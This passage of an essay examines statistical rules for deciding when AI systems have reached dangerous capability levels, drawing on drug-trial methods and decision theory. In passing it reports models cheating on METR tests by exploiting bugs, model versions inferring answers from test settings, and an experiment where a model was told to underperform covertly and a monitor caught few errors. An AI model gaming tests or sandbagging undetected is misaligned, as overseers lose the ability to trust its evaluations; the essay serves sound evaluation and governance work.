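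The developer also has to choose the margin before seeing the results. If it tried and failed to show that a system beats experts, then picked a margin that the result satisfied, the FDA would not accept the result as sufficient evidence of non-inferiority.

### How a passing result can mislead

A system can pass a large, carefully calculated comparison with experts because the test was too easy to distinguish good researchers from bad ones. Suppose experts and the system both solve 95% of 300 tasks, so the system's shortfall is probably no more than about three points. If untrained people also solve 95%, the test does not measure research ability.

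The FDA uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size if there is one. It warns that even well-designed trials of treatments for depression and anxiety often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If two drugs do equally well in such a trial, they may both have worked or both have failed. A test comparing an AI system with experts can address this problem by including a third group that should do badly. If the test can't separate that group from the experts, it can't support a claim that the system matches the experts. This can happen when the test is so hard that everyone fails or so easy that everyone does well.

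Careless marking causes a similar problem. If a grader reverses 20% of the verdicts at random, every true gap shrinks to 60% of its size. A system that is really 15 points worse than experts would appear only 9 points worse, inside the 10-point margin, and testing it on more tasks would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Sloppy work can thus make a non-inferiority trial succeed, whereas it tends to make a trial fail when the aim is to show that a drug is better.

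The comparison group may also be weaker than it sounds, because the experts may have too little time, unfamiliar tools or no reason to try hard. Matching their performance under these conditions doesn't show that a system could replace them in their normal work. The FDA has a similar concern about trials that compare a new drug with an established one, since the established drug may not have worked as well in the new trial as it did in earlier ones.

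The standard can also weaken over several comparisons. Axelsson describes the worry that treatment B may be slightly worse than A, and C slightly worse than B, while each passes its own test. If a developer compared each new system with the last one it had judged equal to experts, a 10-point margin could allow a 30-point shortfall after three rounds. The developer should therefore compare each new system with the human experts themselves.

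### Three recent claims

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents beat experienced people at part of a researcher's job. The team, from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten bad behaviors, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, testing methods and learning from one another's results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip.

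For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't test and revise it. On all seven problems, the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect score than the best human idea did, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities too much.

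Chance alone is a poor explanation for the agents' seven wins out of seven, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side had an even chance of winning each time. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people submitted about four ideas per problem. Even if both sides drew their scores from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have more resources, time and incentive to develop strong ideas.

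The team writes of the human baseline that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". They see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale people can't match. That ability is useful, especially since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher cost $150. The best methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the result doesn't show that the agents match a researcher who can also run experiments and change course. A fairer comparison would be expensive. Paying experts $150 an hour to do 300 eight-hour tasks would cost $360,000.

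Chen and colleagues' tasks also came with scores for the agents to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied research without a ready-made score. They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

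They gave the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went similarly.

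The lower-bound rule doesn't justify declaring that these systems can do open-ended research. Even if both papers had been good enough to publish, the lower bound on the agents' success rate would have been only 22%, which could hardly have supported that declaration. Two failures don't prove much by themselves either, since agents that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The reviews and logs are better evidence than the count because they show what went wrong and that the papers weren't close to acceptable.

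The comparison has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would avoid this, but Kirgis and colleagues point to experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Even an expert's paper, then, wouldn't always pass. They also note that developers can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes, which is the same best-of-150 problem. Their method takes experts days per review, which limited them to two papers, though they plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models.

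In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was a research goal rather than a level in OpenAI's safety framework.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July.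 Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

Those interventions don't contradict the claim, since an intern works under direction. But OpenAI doesn't compare the agents with human interns on the same tasks, or specify a success rate that would count as reaching the goal. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and may have kept those they expected an agent to fail. OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was unsure of the outcome. The company calls its measurement efforts preliminary. The evidence supports the claim that agents now do a lot of useful work for its researchers, but it doesn't demonstrate that they match a human intern. Measured or self-reported productivity gains would be a different kind of evidence.

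### When the claim is a warning

The lower-bound rule suits announcements of achievement much better than warnings of danger, and the same ability can be a reason for either. OpenAI presented its automated intern as an achievement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that at the same time the company's chief scientist published a warning about the dangers of faster AI progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

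A company applying to sell a drug wants a "yes", so the burden of proof gives it a reason to run a large and careful trial. A developer checking for a dangerous ability may prefer a "no", because a declaration could oblige it to improve its security or halt development. The lower-bound rule gives it a "no" whenever the evidence is too weak. The next table shows what happens to a system whose true success rate is 75%, well above the line of 60%.

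| Tasks in the test | Tasks the system must solve | Chance of a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18% |
| 20 | 17 | 23% |
| 50 | 37 | 64% |
| 100 | 69 | 93% |
| 200 | 132 | over 99% |

With 20 tasks, the developer would miss this system more than three times out of four. This could happen without cheating or any wish to miss it, since the developer might choose a small test just to save money. Spending less effort on prompts and tools would also lower the system's score, making a miss even more likely. The developer could still truthfully report that it had kept false alarms below 5%.

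A defender of the rule could answer that the developer should promise a minimum power as well as a maximum error rate. It might commit to a test with at least a 90% chance of detecting a system 15 points above the line, which would take about 100 tasks here. It could also report that the level was "not demonstrated" rather than "not reached", just as Schuirmann insists that a failure to show equivalence doesn't prove that two drugs differ. Both would help, but neither settles what precautions the developer should take while the answer is unknown. If it takes none until someone proves the ability, a weak test still saves it money. If the burden of proof were reversed, so that the level counted as reached until the developer ruled it out, a weak test would instead cost the developer money.

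## Treating the level as reached until it is ruled out

Under the upper-bound rule, a capability level counts as reached unless the upper confidence bound is below the line. The developer must act as if the system has the ability until it has strong enough evidence that the system lacks it. The system that solved 11 of 20 tasks has an upper bound of about 74%, above the 60% line, so the developer would have to treat the level as reached, even though the same result led to no declaration under the lower-bound rule.

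With 20 tasks, the developer can rule the level out only if the system solves 7 or fewer. A system exactly at the line would solve 8 or fewer about 5.7% of the time, just over the permitted 5%, and 7 or fewer about 2% of the time.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

The argument for this rule is that wrongly treating a system as able to automate research is easier to correct than wrongly treating it as unable to. In the first case, the developer can run a better test and lift the precautions. In the second, it may use the system to build a more capable successor, under safeguards meant for something weaker, before anyone notices the mistake. The developer can also get more evidence more easily than anyone else, since it owns the system and pays for the tests.

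The table compares tests of 20 and 200 tasks, where the level counts as reached at 8 and 109 solved tasks respectively.

| True success rate | Chance the level counts as reached, 20 tasks | Chance the level counts as reached, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 58% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 87% | 11% |
| 55% | 94% | 58% |
| 60% | 98% | 95% |

A developer whose system is truly at 40% would face a false alarm more often than not with 20 tasks and almost never with 200, so it has a reason to pay for the larger test. Under the lower-bound rule, a developer that wants a "no" is better off with a small test. Even with 200 tasks, systems just below the line set off a false alarm most of the time.

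As with the lower-bound rule, the developer could still get an undeserved "no" by giving the system poor tools or little time.

### When the system fails every time

Evaluators often try to rule out an ability by setting very hard tasks and watching the system fail all of them. Zero successes in n tries doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance that the system fails once is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails n independent tries in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which such a run of failures would be a one-in-twenty event:

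(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20 failures in 20 tries, it puts the upper bound on the success rate at 15%, and the exact formula gives 13.9%. Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 tries with no successes, and ruling out 1% takes 299. If one try succeeds, ruling out 5% takes 93 tries.

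A 5% success rate can be high enough to worry about because AI systems can easily retry a task. Fifty independent attempts at that rate will produce at least one success about 92% of the time, and a developer can use that success if it can tell which attempts worked, as it can when the task is to make a program run faster.

Published tests of the hardest tasks have used far fewer than 59 trials. The examples below are cybersecurity tests that outside firms ran on OpenAI's models before release. They are reported in the o3 system card (April 2025), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The o3 tasks came from a different, older set.

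| Model | Hardest tasks solved | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 of 4 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 9 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 7 | 35% |

On their own, o3's four failures are compatible with a model that solves half of such tasks. Astra failed seven times and solved none of the hardest challenges, but OpenAI judged from other evidence that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anyone who had relied on those failures to rule out that level would have been wrong.

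The same arithmetic applies to research. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected both AI-written papers, which puts the upper bound on the agents' success rate at 78%. Five rejections in a row would rule out a 50% success rate. Ruling out a 5% rate would take 59 rejections in a row, with a model budget of up to $177,000 ($3,000 per paper) and days of expert reviewing for each paper.

### A limit on the score is not a limit on the ability

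An upper confidence bound allows for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for ability that better prompts or tools might bring out later. It therefore applies only to the model's score in the set-up tested, not to the model's ability.

One of Astra's biology tests shows how far a score can fall below a model's ability. The task was to pick out the one protein in five that binds to a target, using data on 492 binding sites. Astra scored 0.0%, as did a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. If OpenAI ran one problem per site, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate at about 0.6%. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, and it is hard to believe that the stronger model had lost the skill. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a setting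 in the test software.

Refusals can hide ability too. Astra declined to answer many biology questions, so OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get what it calls a conservative upper bound. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, which moved it above the 80% threshold.

A model might also fail on purpose, and then even repeated failures wouldn't rule out the ability. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on tests and to hide it, then used a second AI system to look for signs of this in Astra's written reasoning. This monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on one test and none on another. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it fails tests on purpose without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that if it did so covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

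### Safety margins and early warnings

Developers can allow for hidden ability by testing against a lower threshold than the one they care about. Suppose a developer thinks better tools could raise the system's success rate by 15 points within the next few months. To rule out a success rate of 60% over that period, the developer would have to show that the current rate is below 45%. With 20 tasks, the highest score that rules the level out then falls from 7 to 4.

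Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, agree to include a safety margin of this sort when they decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties, such as whether the model's abilities will improve after the assessment and whether the tests brought out everything it could do. The code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but doesn't give a number, so each company has to choose one and defend it.

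Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a margin to cover the time between tests. The company runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold meant to flag a model if it, or a successor, might reach the capability level before the next round of testing. If scores were rising by 5 points a month and the company tested every three months, the alert threshold would have to be at least 15 points below the score that marks the capability level, with an extra allowance for noise.

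Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed such an alert threshold in early 2025, for help with serious cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google wrote that revisions over the next few months might reach the level. Google sped up its work on safeguards and began setting up a response plan. It had not declared the level reached, but the alert gave it time to prepare, which is the main benefit a developer can expect from one.

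Newman and colleagues, AI policy researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also recommend building margins into thresholds, and argue that companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Outside input matters more for margins than for confidence bounds, because there is no formula for how much ability a test has missed. Without one, a company could choose a margin of two points and call it cautious.

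### Precautions taken without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on the principle behind the upper-bound rule, though not on a calculated bound. The cases below all concern biology or cybersecurity, not AI research.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The capability of concern was helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had reached this level of capability, but could not clearly rule it out, and called the release conditions a "precautionary, provisional action". It did rule out the need for Level 4 safeguards, and it kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at Level 2. The rule required evidence that each model was below each level, and Anthropic believed it had enough in two of the three cases.

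OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, again because it couldn't rule the level out.

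OpenAI has kept giving these ratings to later models. In cybersecurity, it gave the same High rating to three later generations, up to GPT-5.6 in July. In biology, it was still describing Astra's High rating as precautionary in September 2026, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent, and thought laboratory studies might change its mind.

Astra's cybersecurity rating changed faster and in the opposite direction. In July, OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model couldn't produce a working exploit of critical severity against any of the well-defended software in its tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of preliminary results. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet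 stricter security requirements and started monitoring all of the model's agentic work for dangerous actions.

By the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it had much better evidence. In a laboratory test, its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

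A developer that waited for this sort of demonstration would have started its precautions on 1 September. OpenAI started them 25 days earlier, while people inside the company were already using and testing the model. The alarm turned out to be true, but one case is weak evidence of how often such alarms are true. In the biology cases, OpenAI and Anthropic acted without getting an equally clear answer at the time.

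### What OpenAI concluded about Astra and AI research

OpenAI's verdict on Astra in the AI self-improvement category was that the model "does not reach our High threshold", the level of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. OpenAI bases the verdict on five sets of tests:

- finding and fixing 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments
- writing fast low-level code for the company's own hardware
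- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving existing models with further training, given five hours and one high-end chip
- solving 72 problems from machine-learning competitions

Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the bugs and on training the small model, and did well on low-level code. OpenAI compares only the bug result with a threshold. Astra scored 78.05% on the bugs, which corresponds to 32 of 41. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but doesn't say by how much.

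If Astra had one independent try at each bug, the upper bound on its success rate is about 88%. Under the upper-bound rule, the test would then rule the level out if the threshold were 90%, but not if it were 80% or 85%. A model that could fix 85% of such bugs would score this low or lower about 15% of the time. Even a score clearly below the threshold could miss hidden ability, and OpenAI mentions no margin for that here.

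OpenAI has reasons beyond this score to doubt Astra's research ability. It notes that the tests of model training are small and don't show that Astra could design and run a full-scale training project. That is a fair point, but the lower-bound rule applies when there is no proof that a model can do something. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had begun precautions four weeks earlier because it couldn't show that the capability was absent.

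OpenAI announced an automated research intern three days after the system card. Both claims can be true, since an intern can do much less than a mid-career engineer. But they suggest that OpenAI's systems were close enough to the High level that the company should have argued more fully that Astra was below it. On the published evidence, "not demonstrated" would be a safer description than "ruled out".

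### Does the alarm ever stop?

Critics of the upper-bound rule can point out that saturated tests rule nothing out. If a system solves all 20 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is 100%, so the level counts as reached wherever the threshold is set. As models improve, more tests become saturated, and a developer that follows the rule will treat every new model as having reached every level. People would then learn nothing from being told that a model has reached a level, and might stop taking it seriously.

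This problem already arises in AI research. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the tests, that the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work, so on this measurement alone, the upper-bound rule could hardly rule out any level of research ability.

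METR didn't consider the number robust. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, because the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible way to reach a view, but it differs from showing that an upper bound is below a threshold.

Developers can respond by writing harder tests, as OpenAI keeps doing, but one of its sets stayed difficult for only about five months. OpenAI built that set from 63 hacking challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, its February model, rarely solved. By July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them, and by September it had retired the set. Tests based on new material may last longer. For biology, OpenAI now uses unpublished experimental results, and Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four of the current tests.

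If a capability level requires several skills, a developer can rule it out by showing that the system lacks one of them, even if the system has a perfect score on the rest. Replacing a research staff requires choosing worthwhile questions and keeping a project on course for months, so a developer would learn more from a good test of either skill than from another 200 coding tasks. Anthropic pointed to a missing skill of this kind when it argued that Claude Opus 4.5 would go off course over several weeks. But tests of such skills are the slowest and most expensive to run, and a developer releasing a new model every two months may not finish one in time.

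The other reply is to make the response depend on how much the developer knows. If a level has not been ruled out, the developer could monitor the system more closely, tighten access and set a deadline for further tests, while reserving the most disruptive measures for levels it has good evidence the system has reached. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Astra in August, when it paused only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements. If a level can never be ruled out, permanent monitoring is tolerable, but a halt to development, which OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement calls for, would be much harder to accept.

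But graded responses weaken the rule's protection. A developer that wants to avoid the full precautions can leave a model in the "not ruled out" category indefinitely, just as it could leave one in the "not demonstrated" category under the lower-bound rule. A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. For example, the developer could commit in advance to taking the full precautions unless it rules the level out within 60 days, which would restore its reason to run a serious test.

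## Declaring when the expected cost of silence is higher

A developer following the expected-cost rule declares that a system has reached a capability level when staying silent has a higher expected cost than declaring. The decision depends on how likely it is that the system has reached the level, and on how bad a false declaration or a missed one would be.

### From two costs to a cut-off

The rule comes from statistical decision theory, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) judges a procedure by the average loss from its wrong decisions plus the average cost of collecting the data. One of his examples is inspecting a batch of factory goods, where someone has to accept or reject the whole batch after checking only part of it.

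Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system has reached the level. C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, both compared with making the right decision. C_miss therefore includes only harm that the precautions would have prevented. The developer has two options:

- declare, which is a mistake with probability 1 − p and has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false
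- stay silent, which is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of p × C_miss

Declaring is cheaper when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false. Moving every p to the left gives p × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false, and therefore:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This cut-off depends only on the cost ratio R = C_miss / C_false, and equals 1 / (1 + R). The last column of the table applies it to the invented test of 20 tasks with a line of 60%, assuming the evaluator started with a uniform prior, which treats every true success rate as equally likely.

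| Cost ratio | Declare if the probability is above | Lowest score that leads to a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13 of 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 11 of 20 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 of 20 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7 of 20 |

After a test, this evaluator's beliefs about the true rate follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are the number of tasks solved plus one and the number failed plus one. A score of 11 out of 20 gives Beta(12, 10), and hence the 31% probability that the true rate is above 60%. Declaring then has an expected cost of 0.69 × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of 0.31 × C_miss. The developer should declare only if a miss costs more than about 2.2 (0.69 / 0.31) times as much as a false alarm.

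A developer could apply this separately to each precaution. Suppose that failing to monitor a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as monitoring a harmless one, but that failing to halt development is only as bad as halting it needlessly. A probability of 31% would then easily justify monitoring, but not a halt. The developer therefore has a reason to respond in stages and a way to work out where each stage should begin.

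The calculation treats all misses as equally bad, whether the system's true rate is 61% or 90%. Wald's batch example instead makes the loss proportional to the distance from the line. With a cost per percentage point for each kind of mistake, the developer would declare on 11 of 20 only if the cost ratio were above about 3.8, because a system above the line would probably be only slightly above it, by 6 points on average, while one below the line would fall short by 11.

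### Why small tests need exact probabilities

Many evaluators still calculate error bars from the bell-curve approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked how well this works on small tests by simulating 80,000 sets of results from models with known success rates and counting how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% bell-curve intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

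The failure is most obvious when a system solves every task. The formula for the standard error then gives zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even with only 20 tasks. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian 95% interval for those 20 tasks runs from 84% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this method or the Wilson interval, an older formula that also works well on small samples. When questions came in related groups, such as several questions about one text, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave the right coverage at every sample size.

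If the system solves 11 of 20, the bell curve is only slightly off. It gives a 33% probability that the system is above the line, while the beta distribution gives 31%. The error matters more at high cost ratios, because the decision then depends on the tail of the distribution. If the system solves 7 of 20 and the cost ratio is 100, the cut-off is 0.99%. The developer would stay silent using the bell curve, which gives 0.95%, but would declare using the beta distribution, which gives 1.2%.

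### The cost ratios behind the other rules

The best-estimate and confidence-bound rules don't mention costs, but a developer that follows either one implicitly assumes a particular ratio between the costs of the two possible mistakes. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, show this for factories that approve a supplier's process. They write each rule as a pass mark set k standard errors above the line, and derive k from the costs. If both mistakes cost the same, k is zero, which gives the best-estimate rule. If wrongly approving a process costs 19 times as much as wrongly rejecting one, k is 1.645, which gives the 95% lower-bound rule.

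Declaring that a capability level has been reached corresponds to approving the process, so the lower-bound rule is right for a developer that considers a false alarm 19 times as bad as a miss. The upper-bound rule leads to a declaration whenever the probability that the level has been reached is above about 5%, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

With 20 tasks the match is approximate, because scores are whole numbers and the exact bounds are somewhat conservative. The best-estimate rule's pass mark of 12 suits cost ratios from about 1.1 to 2.2. The lower-bound rule's mark of 17 suits a developer that considers a false alarm 26 to 90 times as bad as a miss. The upper-bound rule's mark of 8 suits one that considers a miss 27 to 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

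The next table gives the average cost of each rule's mistakes when the actual costs are different. The averages are in multiples of the cost of one false alarm and assume that all true success rates are equally likely.

| Rule | Pass mark | Average cost at a ratio of 1 | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound | 17 | 0.21 | 2.10 | 21.0 |
| Best-estimate | 12 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| Upper-bound | 8 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
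| Expected-cost | 13, 10 or 7 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the lower-bound rule has more than ten times the expected cost of the expected-cost rule. The upper-bound rule has only a slightly higher expected cost than the expected-cost rule, although it implies that a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

These comparisons assume a fixed test. A developer might choose a confidence-bound rule because it affects how much testing the developer does, which the table doesn't show. But it is fair to ask whether a company that requires 95% confidence before warning anyone really thinks a needless warning is 19 times as bad as a missed one.

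### When another test is worth its price

Often the best response to weak evidence is to get more. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis came across a problem of this kind as analysts for the US government in the Second World War. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, it led Wald to invent sequential analysis, in which an investigator looks at the results so far and then either decides or collects more data.

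More data is valuable only because it might change the decision. Suppose the system has solved 11 of 20 tasks and the cost ratio is 3. A developer that decides now should declare, at an expected cost of 0.69 times the cost of a false alarm. To value another 20 tasks, the developer updates the probability for each possible second score, picks the decision with the lower expected cost, and averages these costs, weighted by how likely each score is. The expected cost falls to 0.39, so the extra tasks are worth up to 0.30 times the cost of a false alarm.

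| Cost ratio | Verdict on 11 of 20 | Chance that 20 more tasks reverse it | Most that the 20 tasks are worth, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay silent | 20% | 0.09 |
| 3 | Declare | 57% | 0.30 |
| 10 | Declare | 22% | 0.14 |
| 100 | Declare | 4% | 0.02 |

If a false alarm costs $1 million and each task costs $3,000 to run, the second test costs $60,000. The test is worth about $300,000 at a cost ratio of 3, but only about $20,000 at a ratio of 100, because the developer would then almost certainly declare anyway.

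The table leaves out what happens during the test. Suppose that the cost ratio is 10, that the costs of either mistake build up evenly over a year, and that the second test takes a month. Leaving aside the price of the test, the expected costs are:

- declare now and do no more testing: 0.69
- declare now, test, and lift the precautions if the result allows: 0.56
- stay silent until the test is finished: 0.76

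The extra test is worth running, but delaying the declaration until it is finished is worse than declaring without ever running it. A developer should not wait if a month of unguarded use would do more harm than the new information is likely to prevent. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened security first and continued testing.

Someone who doesn't trust any prior can still put a value on more data. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) proposes the A-value, the highest price at which a follow-up study is still worth running. Calculating it takes only the first study's estimate and standard error, plus an assumption about how precise the follow-up would be. Instead of using a prior, the method finds the decision with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the average loss compared with someone who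 knew the truth and acted at once. Readers can compare the A-value with what they think another study would cost.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculated A-values for 42 evaluations of programmes that give people cash. For a rollout costing $10 million, the median A-value was only about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000 because a few programmes were both important and uncertain. If a follow-up cost $500,000, it would be worth running for only three of the 42. An AI developer with dozens of possible tests could rank them in the same way instead of repeating whichever is easiest. But Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave out the benefits lost while waiting. They say this is reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy, but a company that releases a new model every two months can't assume the delay will be that short.

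More tasks of the same kind also can't remove doubts about what the tasks measure. Suppose the developer thinks a system below the line still has a 10% chance of having the ability, perhaps because better tools would bring it out. Then no score on this suite can push p below 10%. If the cost ratio is above 9, the developer would have to declare whatever the score, so another 1,000 tasks could not change the decision. A different kind of test, such as a trial of the system on a real research project, could still be very useful.

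### Can a developer pick the answer it wants?

The obvious objection is that a developer can choose a prior and a cost ratio that produce the verdict it prefers. The evaluator who gave full weight to the previous model's score of 8 out of 20 put the probability at about 5%, so the developer should declare only if a miss were more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator who expected the new system to solve 16 of 20, and gave that expectation as much weight as the test, would put the probability at 82%. The developer should then declare unless a false alarm were at least 4.6 times as bad as a miss. Such priors can come from trends across models, and people disagree about how far to trust those trends.

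A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because before any testing it puts a 40% probability on a true success rate above the 60% line, or odds of 2 to 3. Solving 11 of 20 tasks lowers those odds by only about a third, so much of the final 31% probability comes from the prior.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to apply the expected-cost rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. In Kaur's version, the developer should hold back a model if this product is above 1:

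prior odds that it is unsafe × strength of the evidence × cost ratio

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. Exaggerating any of the three numbers tenfold has the same effect, so a developer can offset strong evidence of danger by claiming that a miss would do little harm.

The costs may be even harder to defend than the prior. Wald treats them as given but concedes that they can be hard to express in numbers, especially when the decision is whether to accept a scientific hypothesis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for basing thresholds for AI misuse on expected harm, but for biological weapons it lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage. For automated AI research, it instead proposes a threshold based on the rate of AI progress. Since even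 a paper that favors expected harm uses another measure for AI research, a developer's claim that the cost ratio is exactly 10 deserves some suspicion.

Developers can prevent some of the manipulation by fixing the cost ratio and prior odds before the test. Kaur, who works at a vendor's research lab, wants evaluators to register their decision criteria in advance and publish the two numbers behind them. These numbers then determine how large the test has to be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, the developer would need 915 answers in a row without a harmful one to justify release. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 92,000.

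Even when the numbers are fixed in advance, a developer that has already tested earlier snapshots of a model can guess the score and choose its prior to match. Outsiders should therefore have some say in both numbers, particularly since much of the harm from a miss may fall on them.

The developer could also do without a prior. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains that Wald suggested minimizing the worst-case expected cost when nobody has a subjective probability. In the 20-task example, the worst case is a system very close to the line. Minimizing the expected cost in that case gives pass marks of 13, 11, 9 and 7 for cost ratios of 1, 3, 10 and 100. These match the marks under a uniform prior, except that the third differs by one task. This method removes the temptation to tune the prior, but it ignores anything the developer knew before the test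 and still requires a cost ratio.

A developer that can't defend one cost ratio can publish the ratio at which its verdict would flip. Under a uniform prior, this is 2.2 for a score of 11 out of 20, 4.7 for 10, 11 for 9 and 27 for 8. Readers who think a miss is anywhere from 3 to 300 times as bad as a false alarm would all declare at a score of 11, so they don't need to agree on a ratio. At a score of 9, someone with a ratio of 3 would stay silent and someone with a ratio of 30 would declare. Publishing the flip point makes this disagreement about values and consequences visible, but someone still has to decide whether to declare.

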